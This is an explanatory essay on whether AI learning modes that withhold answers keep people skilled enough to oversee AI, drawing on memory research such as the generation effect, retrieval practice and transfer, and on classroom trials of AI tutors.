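# Whether AI assistants that withhold answers preserve the human skills needed for oversight

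## What withholding answers is meant to protect

An answer-withholding assistant is an AI system that gives hints, questions or evidence instead of the answer, or delays the answer until the user has made an attempt. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one, mainly for students, because they expect people to learn more from working a problem out than from reading its solution. Such assistants might also help professionals, whose work increasingly consists of checking what AI systems produce. Checking work is hard for someone who never learned to do it or has lost the skill. If withholding answers keeps professionals in practice, it might also keep them able to supervise AI.

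Suppose a developer's program loses a customer's order whenever the payment service fails to respond, and she asks her coding assistant for a fix. Ordinarily the assistant would edit the file and report that it had finished. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, has a Learning style in which it writes the routine code but leaves a few lines for the user when it reaches a real design decision, such as how to handle an error. It marks the gap with a "TODO(human)" comment, explains what already exists, what to write and what to weigh, and then stops. The developer has to decide whether the program should try the payment again, at the risk of charging the customer twice, or hold the order and alert someone. After she writes the lines, the assistant comments on her code and carries on.

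This takes her a few minutes. Having thought about double charging once, she may notice next year when an AI-written change gets it wrong, and the case for withholding the answer depends on whether she does.

Assistants withhold answers in three main ways. Some give only hints, asking what the user has tried and pointing towards a next step. Others show their answer only after the user has made an attempt. For example, a doctor might have to enter a diagnosis before seeing the software's. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing for interface rules like this, which make a person think before seeing or accepting AI advice. The third way is to present evidence without a conclusion. A bank's software could list the odd transactions in an account and leave the investigator to decide whether they amount to fraud. Products mix these forms. The developer's case is closest to the second, except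 that the assistant comments on her code instead of showing its own version.

### The learning modes on offer

The best-known products mostly give hints. OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025, with college students in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that the feature runs on written instructions to the model, which the company drafted with teachers, scientists and education specialists. OpenAI chose instructions over retraining because it could revise them quickly, and it accepted some inconsistent behaviour as a result. The current help page, OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, says that study mode may ask users, for example, what they already know, where they got stuck, or which step they would try next. It also warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer.

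Google took the other technical route, training a family of models called LearnLM for teaching and building their abilities into Gemini, its general assistant. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) explains that better prompting alone had not produced a meaningful learning tool. Guided Learning breaks a problem into steps and asks the user open-ended questions. In November 2026 Google began to bring it to every Google Classroom in the world and to test it in Search for some American schools, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). Google's own announcement, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), presents the rollout as a way to foster critical thinking.

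Anthropic's version, Learning, used to be a default style in the Claude chat application. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* describes a change that makes it a "skill", an add-on that users have to find in a directory and install. In Claude Code, Learning remains a built-in option, on the same menu as a Proactive style that does roughly the opposite. With Proactive, the assistant starts work at once and makes reasonable assumptions about routine decisions.

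Nearly all of this withholding is voluntary. Students can leave ChatGPT's study mode by deleting a tag from the message box. According to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*, Gemini users enter Guided Learning by clicking on it, and Anthropic notes that an output style is an instruction that nothing enforces. The exceptions mostly apply to young people. Administrators of some workspaces in ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, can require study mode, although OpenAI exempts conversations in Projects and in customised GPTs. Parents can schedule hours in which new chats start in study mode. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT can also detect when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut through an assignment and redirect them to study mode. Experienced engineers and radiologists face no such controls, so withholding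 can protect their skills only if they or their employers choose it over a faster tool that is one click away.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and not using it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because a tool did the work from the start. The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, a news article about junior programmers, calls this the more awkward of the two problems because companies are already hiring fewer of the people it affects. Overreliance, a separate problem, is accepting an AI output that is wrong. It often results from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence that one has or could easily get.

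Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and accepting a wrong output can each occur without the others. Imagine a tax adviser with twenty years' experience whose software has prepared every return correctly for the past five. She has never accepted a wrong output, because there were none, but she may no longer be able to prepare a difficult return herself. Her trainee has used the same software since his first day and cannot prepare a difficult return either, because he never learned how. A colleague who still prepares several returns a week by hand has kept his skill, but late on a Friday he approves a faulty return without reading it.

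The remedies differ. More practice would help the first adviser and the trainee, but the man down the corridor has plenty of practice and needs a reason to look. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Designing Against Deskilling*. They observe that much research on reliance is about how people should treat advice that may be wrong, but that correct help can also harm someone who is learning, because it does the thinking for them. A perfectly accurate assistant would eliminate overreliance but not deskilling.

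Overreliance can also have lasting effects. The Next Web reports that an article in *Nature Medicine* uses the term "mis-skilling" for when a trainee uncritically accepts an AI error and learns it as fact. The trainee may then judge other outputs, including correct ones, against the mistake.

### What oversight asks of a person

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and stepping in when its behaviour or output is wrong, which takes more than having a person somewhere in the process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between a human *in* the loop, without whose contribution the process yields no output, and a human *on* the loop, who stands outside the normal process and can prevent, change or override its results. On this account, oversight proper is the corrective role. Someone who must approve every output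 and does so routinely is not correcting anything. The paper also holds that effective assessment needs a capacity for judgement at least partly independent of the system. Skill matters here because a person whose whole understanding of a case comes from the assistant has nothing to check its output against.

European law has similar requirements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Faas and colleagues give AI that grades or assesses students as an example. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act expects overseers to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, interpret outputs, and be able to intervene or to disregard, override or reverse what the system produced. A manufacturer can provide some of this with a button, but the rest depends on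 the overseer's own knowledge and judgement. Noticing an anomaly requires knowing what normal looks like, and disregarding a recommendation on good grounds requires a view of one's own. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks include little about whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision.

Faas and colleagues point out that oversight depends not only on skill but also on what overseers can know about the system, what they have the power to change, whether they can stay attentive, and what motivates them. An expert who faces hundreds of approval requests a day may stop reading them, and a learning mode will not prevent that.

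The suspicion that automation erodes the skills its supervisors need is much older than language models. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, which leaves the operator least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Automation takes over the routine cases, while a person watches and steps in when the machine fails. Stepping in requires the full skill, often in an unusual situation and under time pressure, but the person maintained that skill by handling the routine cases that are now automated. Even diligent operators can lose skill this way, and making the machine more reliable does not help, because rarer failures leave them further out of practice.

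Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, bring the same irony into office work. Their remedies include deliberate friction in the software, and workplace procedures that preserve professional skill. An answer-withholding assistant seems to offer both, because it returns some routine cases to the person using it. Bainbridge's argument makes this idea appealing, but it does not settle how many cases a person needs to stay competent, or whether answering an assistant's questions is the right kind of practice.

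### The five links

For withholding to improve oversight by way of skill, five things must hold:

1. Withholding the answer makes the user put in effort.
2. The effort builds a skill, or maintains one.
3. The skill lasts.
4. The skill transfers from doing the work to checking it.
5. The person uses the skill when the AI errs.

The first link can fail because a user can switch the mode off, open a different assistant, or guess until the hints give the solution away. Maier and colleagues list evasion as a drawback of withholding, along with the risk that it discourages weaker learners and makes them more dependent on the system. The second link relies on memory research, especially on desirable difficulties, which are conditions that make practice harder and slower but improve later performance if the learner can overcome them. That condition matters because a learner can work hard for an hour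 and still be stuck.

The third link concerns retention, which is how much of the learning remains after a delay, so a quiz at the end of the lesson cannot measure it. For an overseer, the relevant delay may be very long, because a good system rarely makes mistakes.

Transfer means using what one has learned on new material or on a different kind of task, and for oversight the different task matters most. A common way to measure skill is an unaided test, which people take without the assistant after a period of practice, and which typically asks them to recall something or solve a problem. An overseer has a verification task, which is to judge whether a finished output is right and find what is wrong with it. The skills overlap, but someone who writes a contract chooses each clause and knows why it is there, while someone who reviews one has to reconstruct another person's reasoning and notice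 problems such as a clause missing from a fluent, confidently written text. Many good editors could not have written the books they correct, and good writers overlook errors in other people's drafts. A higher score on an unaided test is therefore a reason to expect better checking, but it does not establish it.

The fifth link is whether a person uses the skill they have. The adviser who approved the faulty return on a Friday evening had everything the first four links provide, but he did not use his skill.

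Losses compound because each link depends on the one before it. If, for illustration, four out of five people got past each of the five links, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would catch an error because the assistant withheld answers. Strong evidence for one link is therefore little evidence that the whole chain holds.

An interface that requires a person's judgement before showing the AI's may also help them catch an error on the spot, simply because they looked, without teaching them anything that lasts. That benefit would be worthwhile, but it would disappear with the interface, so an experiment that finds it is not evidence about whether skill is preserved.

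The second link covers two different processes, building a skill and maintaining it. A student who is building a skill does not yet know the method, so nearly every problem can teach her something, and a well-placed hint may show her what she was missing. An experienced professional already knows the method and needs occasions to use it. Asking him which step he would try next may only delay him, and he might do better to handle some of his cases without an assistant. Bainbridge's argument is about maintaining skill, but the companies built their learning modes chiefly for people acquiring it, so good results with students do not show that these modes would work for the professionals whose oversight is at stake.

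Researchers also need different evidence for the two processes. They can teach people something new and test them in an afternoon. Skills that took years to form may take months to fade, so observing their loss requires long records of people at work, such as hospitals' colonoscopy records. The same person can also face both risks. Mitchell and colleagues mention an experienced developer who uses an AI agent to write in a programming language new to her. She could lose her judgement about how to structure a program, and she might never gain command of the new language.

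## What memory research predicts

The case for withholding answers relies mainly on psychology experiments from long before AI assistants existed, mostly with university students learning word lists or short texts. These experiments give good reason to expect that people who work for an answer will remember it longer, but much weaker reason to expect that they will get better at finding mistakes in someone else's work.

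### Why practice can mislead

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, the psychologists who developed the idea of desirable difficulties, distinguish performance from learning in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011). Performance is what a teacher can observe during a lesson. Learning is a lasting change in knowledge, which a teacher can only infer later. One of their examples is an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, who taught students formulas for the volumes of unusual solids. Some students practised one kind of solid at a time, while others practised all the kinds in mixed order. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the other group solved 20%. Students usually perform worse during mixed practice, so a teacher who judged by the lesson would probably have chosen the less effective method.

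Learners make the same misjudgement about themselves. Kornell and Bjork asked people to study paintings by twelve artists and then to say who had painted some new ones. Most people did better when the artists' works were mixed together than when they were grouped by artist, but most believed the opposite. *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) reports that most participants still thought grouping had worked better for them even after researchers told them that 90% of people learn better from mixed practice. Users who can switch off a learning mode with a click may do so because it feels as if it isn't working, and a company that measures satisfaction may conclude that they were right.

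The Bjorks explain the gap between performance and learning with two quantities. Storage strength is how well established a memory is and how richly it connects with related knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, given the cues at hand. The address where someone has lived for many years is high in both. The address of a shop they first visited this morning has high retrieval strength but very little storage strength, while the name of their best friend from primary school may have high storage strength but be hard to recall. Performance depends entirely on current retrieval strength. Storage strength slows forgetting and makes relearning faster.

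The theory also specifies how practice changes the two strengths:

- The higher an item's storage strength, the more retrieval strength it gains when a person studies or recalls it again.
- The higher its retrieval strength at that moment, the less storage strength it gains.
- Recalling an item does more for both strengths than seeing it again.

The second assumption, which is the least intuitive, implies that some forgetting is useful, because practice helps more when the material is harder to recall. It also implies that reading an answer on a screen is poor practice, because recalling the answer takes almost no effort while it is in view.

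On this theory, deskilling and never-skilling are very different conditions. The Bjorks assume that storage strength, once gained, never declines. A tax adviser whose software has prepared every return for five years would therefore still have her old knowledge stored, and could recover it faster than her trainee could acquire it. That is encouraging for refresher courses but less so for oversight, because she needs the knowledge when a faulty return arrives, and a return that looks correct gives her no reason to refresh it. Nobody can directly check the assumption that storage strength is permanent, either. Bjork and Bjork (2020) acknowledge in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* that researchers infer storage strength from how quickly people forget and relearn.

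The theory also predicts that professionals gain little from one more exercise in a method they use every day, because its retrieval strength is already high. They should gain more from working a case by hand after several weeks away from such cases. If so, an assistant that withheld every answer would waste much of an expert's time, while one that occasionally left a whole case to the expert might preserve more skill per hour.

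### Producing an answer and recalling one

The generation effect is the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. The classic demonstration is Slamecka and Graf's *The Generation Effect* (1978). In their first experiment, 24 psychology students at the University of Toronto went through 100 cards. Half the students saw complete pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". The other half saw "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply a synonym. Other cards used opposites, rhymes, associated words or members of the same category. Everyone said both words aloud, so the two groups spoke the words equally often. The students then looked at sets of three words and picked out the ones they had said earlier. Those who had generated the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices.

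Slamecka and Graf found the effect in four more experiments with different designs and tests. In two of them, it made no difference whether students expected a test. In the last experiment, which used rhyming pairs and five rounds of study and testing, students recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

The benefit may be narrow, since in the third experiment it applied only to the words that students produced. Each student generated the second word in half of the pairs and read it in the other half, and recognised the cue words from both halves about equally well, even though generating an answer had required using the cue. The fifth experiment, which tested recall instead of recognition, left this less certain. If the same holds for coding assistants, filling the gap marked "TODO(human)" will improve a developer's memory of her own few lines but not of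 the surrounding code, which the assistant wrote and she has to oversee.

Generating was also easy in these experiments. In the first one, the median error rate was 6%, and the researchers left the failed items out of the scores. The students already knew the word "fast" and only had to remember that it had come up. An assistant's task is harder, because its hints often have to lead users to something they have never known.

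Retrieval practice, recalling material from memory instead of restudying it, is closer to ordinary study. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down whatever they could remember of the other. They got no feedback on errors or omissions. The design favoured rereading, if anything, because rereading showed students the whole passage again, whereas they could recall only about 70% of it. Different groups took the final test after five minutes, two days or a week.

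A second experiment, with 180 students, varied the amount of recall. One group had four periods of reading, another had three of reading and one of recall, and a third had one of reading and three of recall. The table shows how much of a passage students recalled on the final test in each experiment.

| Practice | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: read, then reread | 81% | 54% | 42% |
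| Experiment 1: read, then recall | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Experiment 2: four periods of reading | 83% | not tested | 40% |
| Experiment 2: three of reading, one of recall | 78% | not tested | 56% |
| Experiment 2: one of reading, three of recall | 71% | not tested | 61% |

Students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but much less after two days or a week. In a second experiment, students with four reading periods read the passage about 14 times, while those who had one reading period and then practiced recall read it 3.4 times. A week later, the students who had read it most remembered far less, although they had been the most confident that they would remember it. A researcher who compared two AI assistants by testing users at the end of the session could therefore easily misjudge which one helps users remember more in the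 long run.

Generation and retrieval practice look alike, but only retrieval practice requires people to try to remember something they learned earlier. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010) showed students a list of words and later gave them fragments of the same words. Some students completed each fragment with the first word that came to mind. Others used it to recall a word from the list, and they remembered the words better afterwards. An assistant's questions may likewise help more when they make a user recall what she learned last week than when they invite a plausible guess.

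### How large the effects are

A 2007 meta-analysis of the generation effect by Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies and found that people remembered material better when they generated it than when they read it, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. An effect of that size would lift a typical student from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 310 experiments, in which people remembered an average of 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. Larger samples tended to show smaller effects, which can be a sign that unsuccessful studies went unpublished, but the estimated advantage for an infinitely large sample was still eight percentage points.

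That average combines two kinds of study design. When the same people generated some items and read others, the advantage of generating was about 14 points. It was about seven points when separate groups did the generating and the reading, probably because people who do both give the generated items extra attention at the expense of the ones they read. Somebody who leaves a learning mode on all the time has no supplied answers to neglect, so seven points is probably the better guide to what the mode could achieve.

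The advantage of generating answers over reading them seems to grow with delay. McCurdy and colleagues found a 10-point advantage on immediate tests and a 16-point advantage on tests more than a day later. But only about one comparison in twenty used the longer delay, and a day is short compared with the months that may pass between an AI system's serious errors. Results with connected text are less favourable. Schindler and Richter (2025), in *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, review their earlier meta-analysis of studies in which learners had to complete texts or put them back in order. The effect did not differ reliably with delay, and it was numerically smallest, at 0.33 standard deviations, on tests between one day and two weeks later.

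The evidence does not quite support the common summary that effort produces learning. In studies that compared easier and harder generation tasks, McCurdy and colleagues found an advantage over reading of 18 points for the easier tasks and 17 for the harder ones. They conclude that the kind of thinking matters more than the amount, although they caution that the studies had no common measure of effort. An assistant can therefore make its users work hard without helping them learn. With an obscure hint, for example, the effort may go into working out what the assistant wants.

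People also remembered more of what they produced when the task gave them more freedom. They remembered 64% in the least restrictive tasks and 53% in the most restrictive. A series of leading questions that leaves only one word to fill in resembles the most restrictive tasks.

Prior knowledge mattered even more. Generation raised scores by about 13 points for real words but not for invented ones, which suggests that a new item needs to connect with something people already know. For numbers, the advantage was 21 points. Much of the work with numbers used calculation, which is closer to a skill than remembering words is. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* also extended the effect to multiplication. Still, most of the evidence is about remembering items, and very little of it tests whether people can do a job.

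### When it is better to show the answer

Difficulty helps only learners who can overcome it, so the best level depends on what a person has already learned, as Bjork and Bjork point out. The psychologist Althea Need Kaminske applies this point to AI in *Unwanted Ease*. She observes that recent experiments with AI help show the same pattern as older work on rereading, with better results during practice and worse results afterwards. She adds that a task can also be too hard to teach anything.

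Instead of struggling with a problem, beginners can study a worked example, a problem with its solution written out step by step. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who solved a series of problems with students who studied a worked solution before each similar problem. The students with worked solutions spent less time learning and later made fewer errors on problems of the same type. Sweller attributes this to the small capacity of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. A beginner who searches for a solution uses up that capacity and may reach the answer without noticing the method.

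The advantage of worked examples fades as people learn. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues studied trade apprentices who were learning to write control programs for electrical relay circuits. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. With further training the difference disappeared, and eventually those who solved problems did better. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. People who already know a method gain nothing from an explanation of it, but they still have to read the explanation and reconcile it with what they know.

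Companies have built their learning modes mainly for students, yet complete beginners have the most to gain from seeing a full solution. However, Sweller and Cooper's students studied the steps of a worked example and then had to solve a similar problem alone. Someone who pastes an AI answer into a document and moves on does neither, so the research on worked examples does not support that habit.

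Leading questions are also guidance that experts do not need, so the expertise reversal effect supports giving experts whole problems to solve alone.

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the problem of when to give students information and when to withhold it the "assistance dilemma". They worked on Cognitive Tutors, programs for school mathematics that follow a student's solution step by step. The tutors mark a wrong step immediately and offer hints on request, each more specific than the last, until the final hint states what to do. Giving information saves time and helps students who are stuck, but they may then do less of the thinking themselves. If the tutor withholds it, students have to produce the step on their own and can stay confused for twenty minutes. Koedinger and Aleven argued that existing theories were not precise enough to predict the right balance for a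 particular student and problem.

Research on expertise suggests starting with full solutions and withdrawing them as competence grows, but this requires estimating how competent the user is. A Cognitive Tutor could do so from a student's record on dozens of similar steps, whereas a chat assistant may have only a few messages to go on.

Feedback also affects how much people learn from trying to recall material. Roediger and Karpicke found a benefit without any feedback, but their students could already recall most of the passage. *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention*, Rowland's 2014 meta-analysis, found larger benefits with feedback, and almost none without it when people had recalled less than half of the material during practice. McCurdy and colleagues describe experiments in which Metcalfe and Kornell had sixth-graders and college students attempt answers they did not yet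 know. The students learned more this way than by reading, even when their first attempt was wrong, as long as they then received the correct answer.

This evidence favours assistants that reveal their answer after the user makes an attempt over assistants that only give hints. In theory, it is also consistent with using cognitive forcing as a training method, because a doctor who enters a diagnosis before seeing the software's makes an attempt and then gets feedback. However, the software's feedback can be wrong, and she may learn its errors too.

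### Whether practice carries over to checking

In 1977 Morris, Bransford and Franks published an experiment that challenged the idea that some ways of studying are simply better than others. Participants heard a sentence with a gap, then a word, and judged whether the word fitted. Some sentences made them think about meaning, for example whether "train" fitted a sentence about something with a silver engine. Others made them think about sound, for example whether "eagle" rhymed with "legal".

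Morris, Bransford and Franks had participants judge some words for meaning and others for sound. On an ordinary recognition test, participants did better with the words they had judged for meaning. Psychologists expected this, because many of them thought that deeper processing, such as thinking about meaning, left a stronger memory. Other participants had to pick out new words that rhymed with the ones they had heard. They recognised about half of the rhymes for words they had judged for sound, but only about a third for words they had judged for meaning. The researchers concluded that practice helps most when the later test calls on the same mental operations, a principle known as transfer-appropriate processing.

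The generation effect and retrieval practice follow the same pattern. McCurdy and colleagues found that generating a word improved memory for details related to its meaning or origin, while reading was better for visual details such as the colour of the type. Roediger and Karpicke suggest that their recall groups did well after a week partly because they had practised writing down a passage from memory, which the final test also required.

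By this reasoning, people who practise producing work should improve mainly at producing it. Their checking should also improve somewhat, because it draws on much of the same knowledge, but they get little practice at searching someone else's work for a fault that may not exist.

Hughes (2023) notes that in the overwhelming majority of studies of retrieval practice, the practice test and the final test are identical. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) collected 192 comparisons in which the two tests differed, from 122 experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In these comparisons, retrieval practice raised final test scores by an average of 0.40 standard deviations relative to seeing the material again.

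Transfer varied widely around the average. It was strongest when the final test used a different format, asked people to apply their knowledge or draw inferences from it, or posed problems in medical diagnosis. It was weakest for material that people had studied but not practised recalling, for facts tested with the question and answer swapped, and for problems that people had learned to solve from worked examples. Transfer was also more likely when the final test required the same response as the practice, when practice involved more elaborate recall or feedback, and when people had done well during practice. When none of these advantages was present, Pan and Rickard often found no positive transfer after correcting for publication bias.

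What people learn from practising recall can be specific to the item they recall. In *Does test-enhanced learning transfer for triple associates?*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2016) had people practise recalling one word in a group of three from the other two. This worked well when the final test was on the same word, but it gave little or no help when the test was on a different word from the group, even though participants had seen all three words equally often.

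The results on medical diagnosis are the most encouraging for oversight, since they involve judging a case and not just recalling a fact. But diagnosing a patient is different from reviewing a finished diagnosis that comes with a persuasive explanation. A little evidence comes from tests that ask people to judge whether something is right. Schindler and Richter's meta-analysis on texts found that completing or reordering a text improved free recall by 0.60 standard deviations and recall with cues by 0.27, but had no effect on tests in which people chose one of several answers or verified statements. Only five results involved verifying statements, and that task is much simpler than reviewing a contract, so this evidence is a reason for caution but too limited to build on.

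Bjork and Bjork describe a well-known success in professional training, in which the law school at Florida International University rebuilt its teaching around desirable difficulties, including frequent self-testing. Its graduates' pass rate on the bar exam had ranked about fifth among Florida's law schools, then ranked first in seven of ten exams. The school's entrance scores do not explain the rise. But the school changed many things at once, so nobody can tell how much retrieval practice contributed. The bar exam also does not test whether candidates can supervise another lawyer's work for a year.

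### Predictions for an answer-withholding assistant

A prediction about withholding answers needs a comparison group. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes experiments on how well people judge new claims after a delay and without AI, depending on how they practised. One group would see the AI's verdict first, and another would see evidence and make a judgement before seeing the verdict. A third would practise without AI, and a fourth would get no further practice. With only the first two groups, researchers could show that withholding the verdict is better than giving it, but not that practising with the assistant is better than practising without one. This matters to employers because they can let staff do some cases by themselves without special software.

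Classroom trials of AI tutors and experiments on later checking can test the following predictions. Unless otherwise noted, the comparison is between an assistant that withholds answers and one that gives them.

1. During practice, people whose assistant withholds answers will work more slowly and make more mistakes. They will also tend to think that they are learning less.
2. On an unaided test a few minutes later, they will have a small advantage or none, and they may do worse. The advantage will be larger after a day or a week. Memory experiments say very little about what will remain after six months.
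3. People who can complete most steps with a hint or two will benefit. Complete beginners will learn more from a full solution followed by a similar problem that they solve alone.
4. Experienced professionals will gain little from hints. Doing whole cases without help will preserve more of their skill, especially if weeks separate the cases.
5. Withholding will work better if the assistant shows and explains the correct answer after the attempt. If it does not, people who get fewer than about half of the steps right will gain almost nothing.
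6. Making the hints harder will not by itself increase learning.
7. People will remember the parts they worked out better than the parts the assistant supplied.
8. The advantage will be largest on a test that repeats the practised task, smaller on new tasks of the same kind, and smallest on finding errors in finished work. An hour spent looking for errors will improve error-finding more than an hour spent producing work from hints.
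9. Compared with people who practise for the same time without AI but with equally good feedback, users of the assistant will have no clear advantage, except where its hints rescue someone who would otherwise have remained stuck.

The eighth prediction matters most for oversight. Suppose a trainee spends a month learning to write programs that total a company's orders by month. Her assistant gives hints and comments on her code. It asks her what will happen to an order that has no date. She realises that her program would skip it and adds a few lines to put such orders in a separate list. Four weeks after the training, she takes three tests without the assistant.

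The first is a recall test, which asks her to name the command that converts text into a date and to list the steps of the method. She should do well on whatever she had to remember for herself during practice. If the assistant always supplied the name of the command, she may be unable to produce it even though she has read it many times.

In the second test, she has to write a program that adds up working hours by employee. This uses most of the operations she practised, so the month of hints should help most here. But she also has to decide what to think about next, which she may not have learned to do because the assistant's questions guided her in a sensible order. A trainee whose assistant gradually stopped asking questions should do better on this test than one who received hints to the end.

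In the third test, she gets sixty lines of finished code that add up a company's refunds. The program runs and prints a neat table, but it leaves out every refund without a date, so the totals are too low. Her training helps here because she once made this mistake and corrected it. Somebody who had only received finished programs might never have thought about missing dates.

But in training, the assistant's question about the missing dates told her where to look, so she practised repairing a weakness that the assistant had already located. On the test she gets no such question and nothing on the screen looks wrong, so she has to suspect that the totals are incomplete before she can use what she knows about dates. She should find the error more often than a trainee who received answers, but the difference should be smaller than on the writing test.

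Transfer-appropriate processing suggests a different exercise for her. The assistant could give her finished programs, some sound and some faulty, and withhold its verdict until she had decided which were faulty. She would practise searching for faults, including searching a sound program and finding none.

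## Classroom trials of AI tutors that hold back answers

In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey practised mathematics either with one of two AI assistants or with only their books and notes. One assistant gave answers on request, while the other gave hints. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found that, on an exam taken without AI, pupils who could get answers did worse than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who got hints did about as well.

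### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

The trial, published in *PNAS* in 2025, covered about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven and roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, and pupils then worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades. The researchers assigned each whole class to one of the three conditions. Because the school places most pupils in classes at random, the groups started out much alike.

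Both assistants ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their written instructions. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the team's working paper, prints both sets of instructions for one problem, which asks for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A few sentences told the unrestricted assistant to tutor the student, follow the student's instructions carefully and help with the problem. A full page told the hint-giving tutor to ask for the student's own work before helping, start with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. Teachers had prepared the rest of that page, which contained the answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the four steps that lead to it, and notes on likely mistakes. For example, if a student thought the slope of the original line was 2, the tutor had to explain that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

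Without AI, pupils scored an average of 28% on the practice problems. The unrestricted assistant raised this by 14 percentage points, a relative gain of 48%, and the hint-giving tutor raised it by 36 points, or 127%. On the exam, pupils without AI averaged 32%. Those who had practised with the unrestricted assistant scored about five points lower, a relative loss of 17%. Those who had practised with the tutor scored 0.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

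These results make a large benefit from the tutor unlikely. Allowing for sampling error, it may have raised exam scores by up to about two points or lowered them by up to about three. Memory research gave little reason to expect a larger benefit, since pupils without AI also had to produce their own answers and the exam came within the same 90 minutes. Pupils who used the tutor might have remembered more a week later, but the researchers did not test them then.

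Pupils misjudged their progress, as learners in the older experiments did. Those with the unrestricted assistant did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor believed it had improved their exam performance.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils with the unrestricted assistant were simply copying its answers. The chat records support this, since the most common message to it was a request for the answer. The assistant was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, but they doubt that the harm came from its errors misleading pupils. On problems where it often reasoned wrongly, pupils scored worse in practice but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as faulty reasoning did, although pupils who were reading the solutions should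 have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

In the same analysis, the unrestricted assistant's estimated gain in practice scores is 36 points on problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, about the same as the tutor's. This suggests that the tutor's lead in practice came largely from its answer key. The estimated exam loss for such problems is 3.5 points instead of 5.4, and could be due to chance. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so an unrestricted assistant might now do less harm, but it might do just as much, because a pupil who copies a correct answer still hasn't practised the method.

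### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students can learn more with AI than without it, even when the AI withholds nothing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. In the March 2026 version, students who had used AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and the gain persisted a week later. Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students with AI spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

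*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in Berlin that tested whether students should have to read by themselves before they can use an AI tutor. In the experiment, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had the tutor beside the text throughout, another got it after ten minutes of reading, and a third had only the text. Immediately afterwards, everyone took the same 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, earning 25 cents for each correct answer.

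The researchers preregistered a prediction that reading first would help. Instead, students with constant access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the text-only group. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 above it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two tutor groups is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. If waiting made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in about one trial in fifteen (p = 0.066).

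The chat records suggest why waiting might hurt. Students with constant access asked more questions as they read on, whereas those who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as the chat opened. Having a tutor mainly benefited students who knew less at the start and those who reported less procrastination.

This was a weak test of withholding, though. The students who waited spent ten minutes reading rather than attempting an answer. They were not asked to recall what they had read, and they could not take notes. Once the chat opened, students in both groups could ask the tutor anything, but those who had waited had ten fewer minutes to do so. The experiment still counts against the idea that keeping AI away at the start of a task is good in itself.

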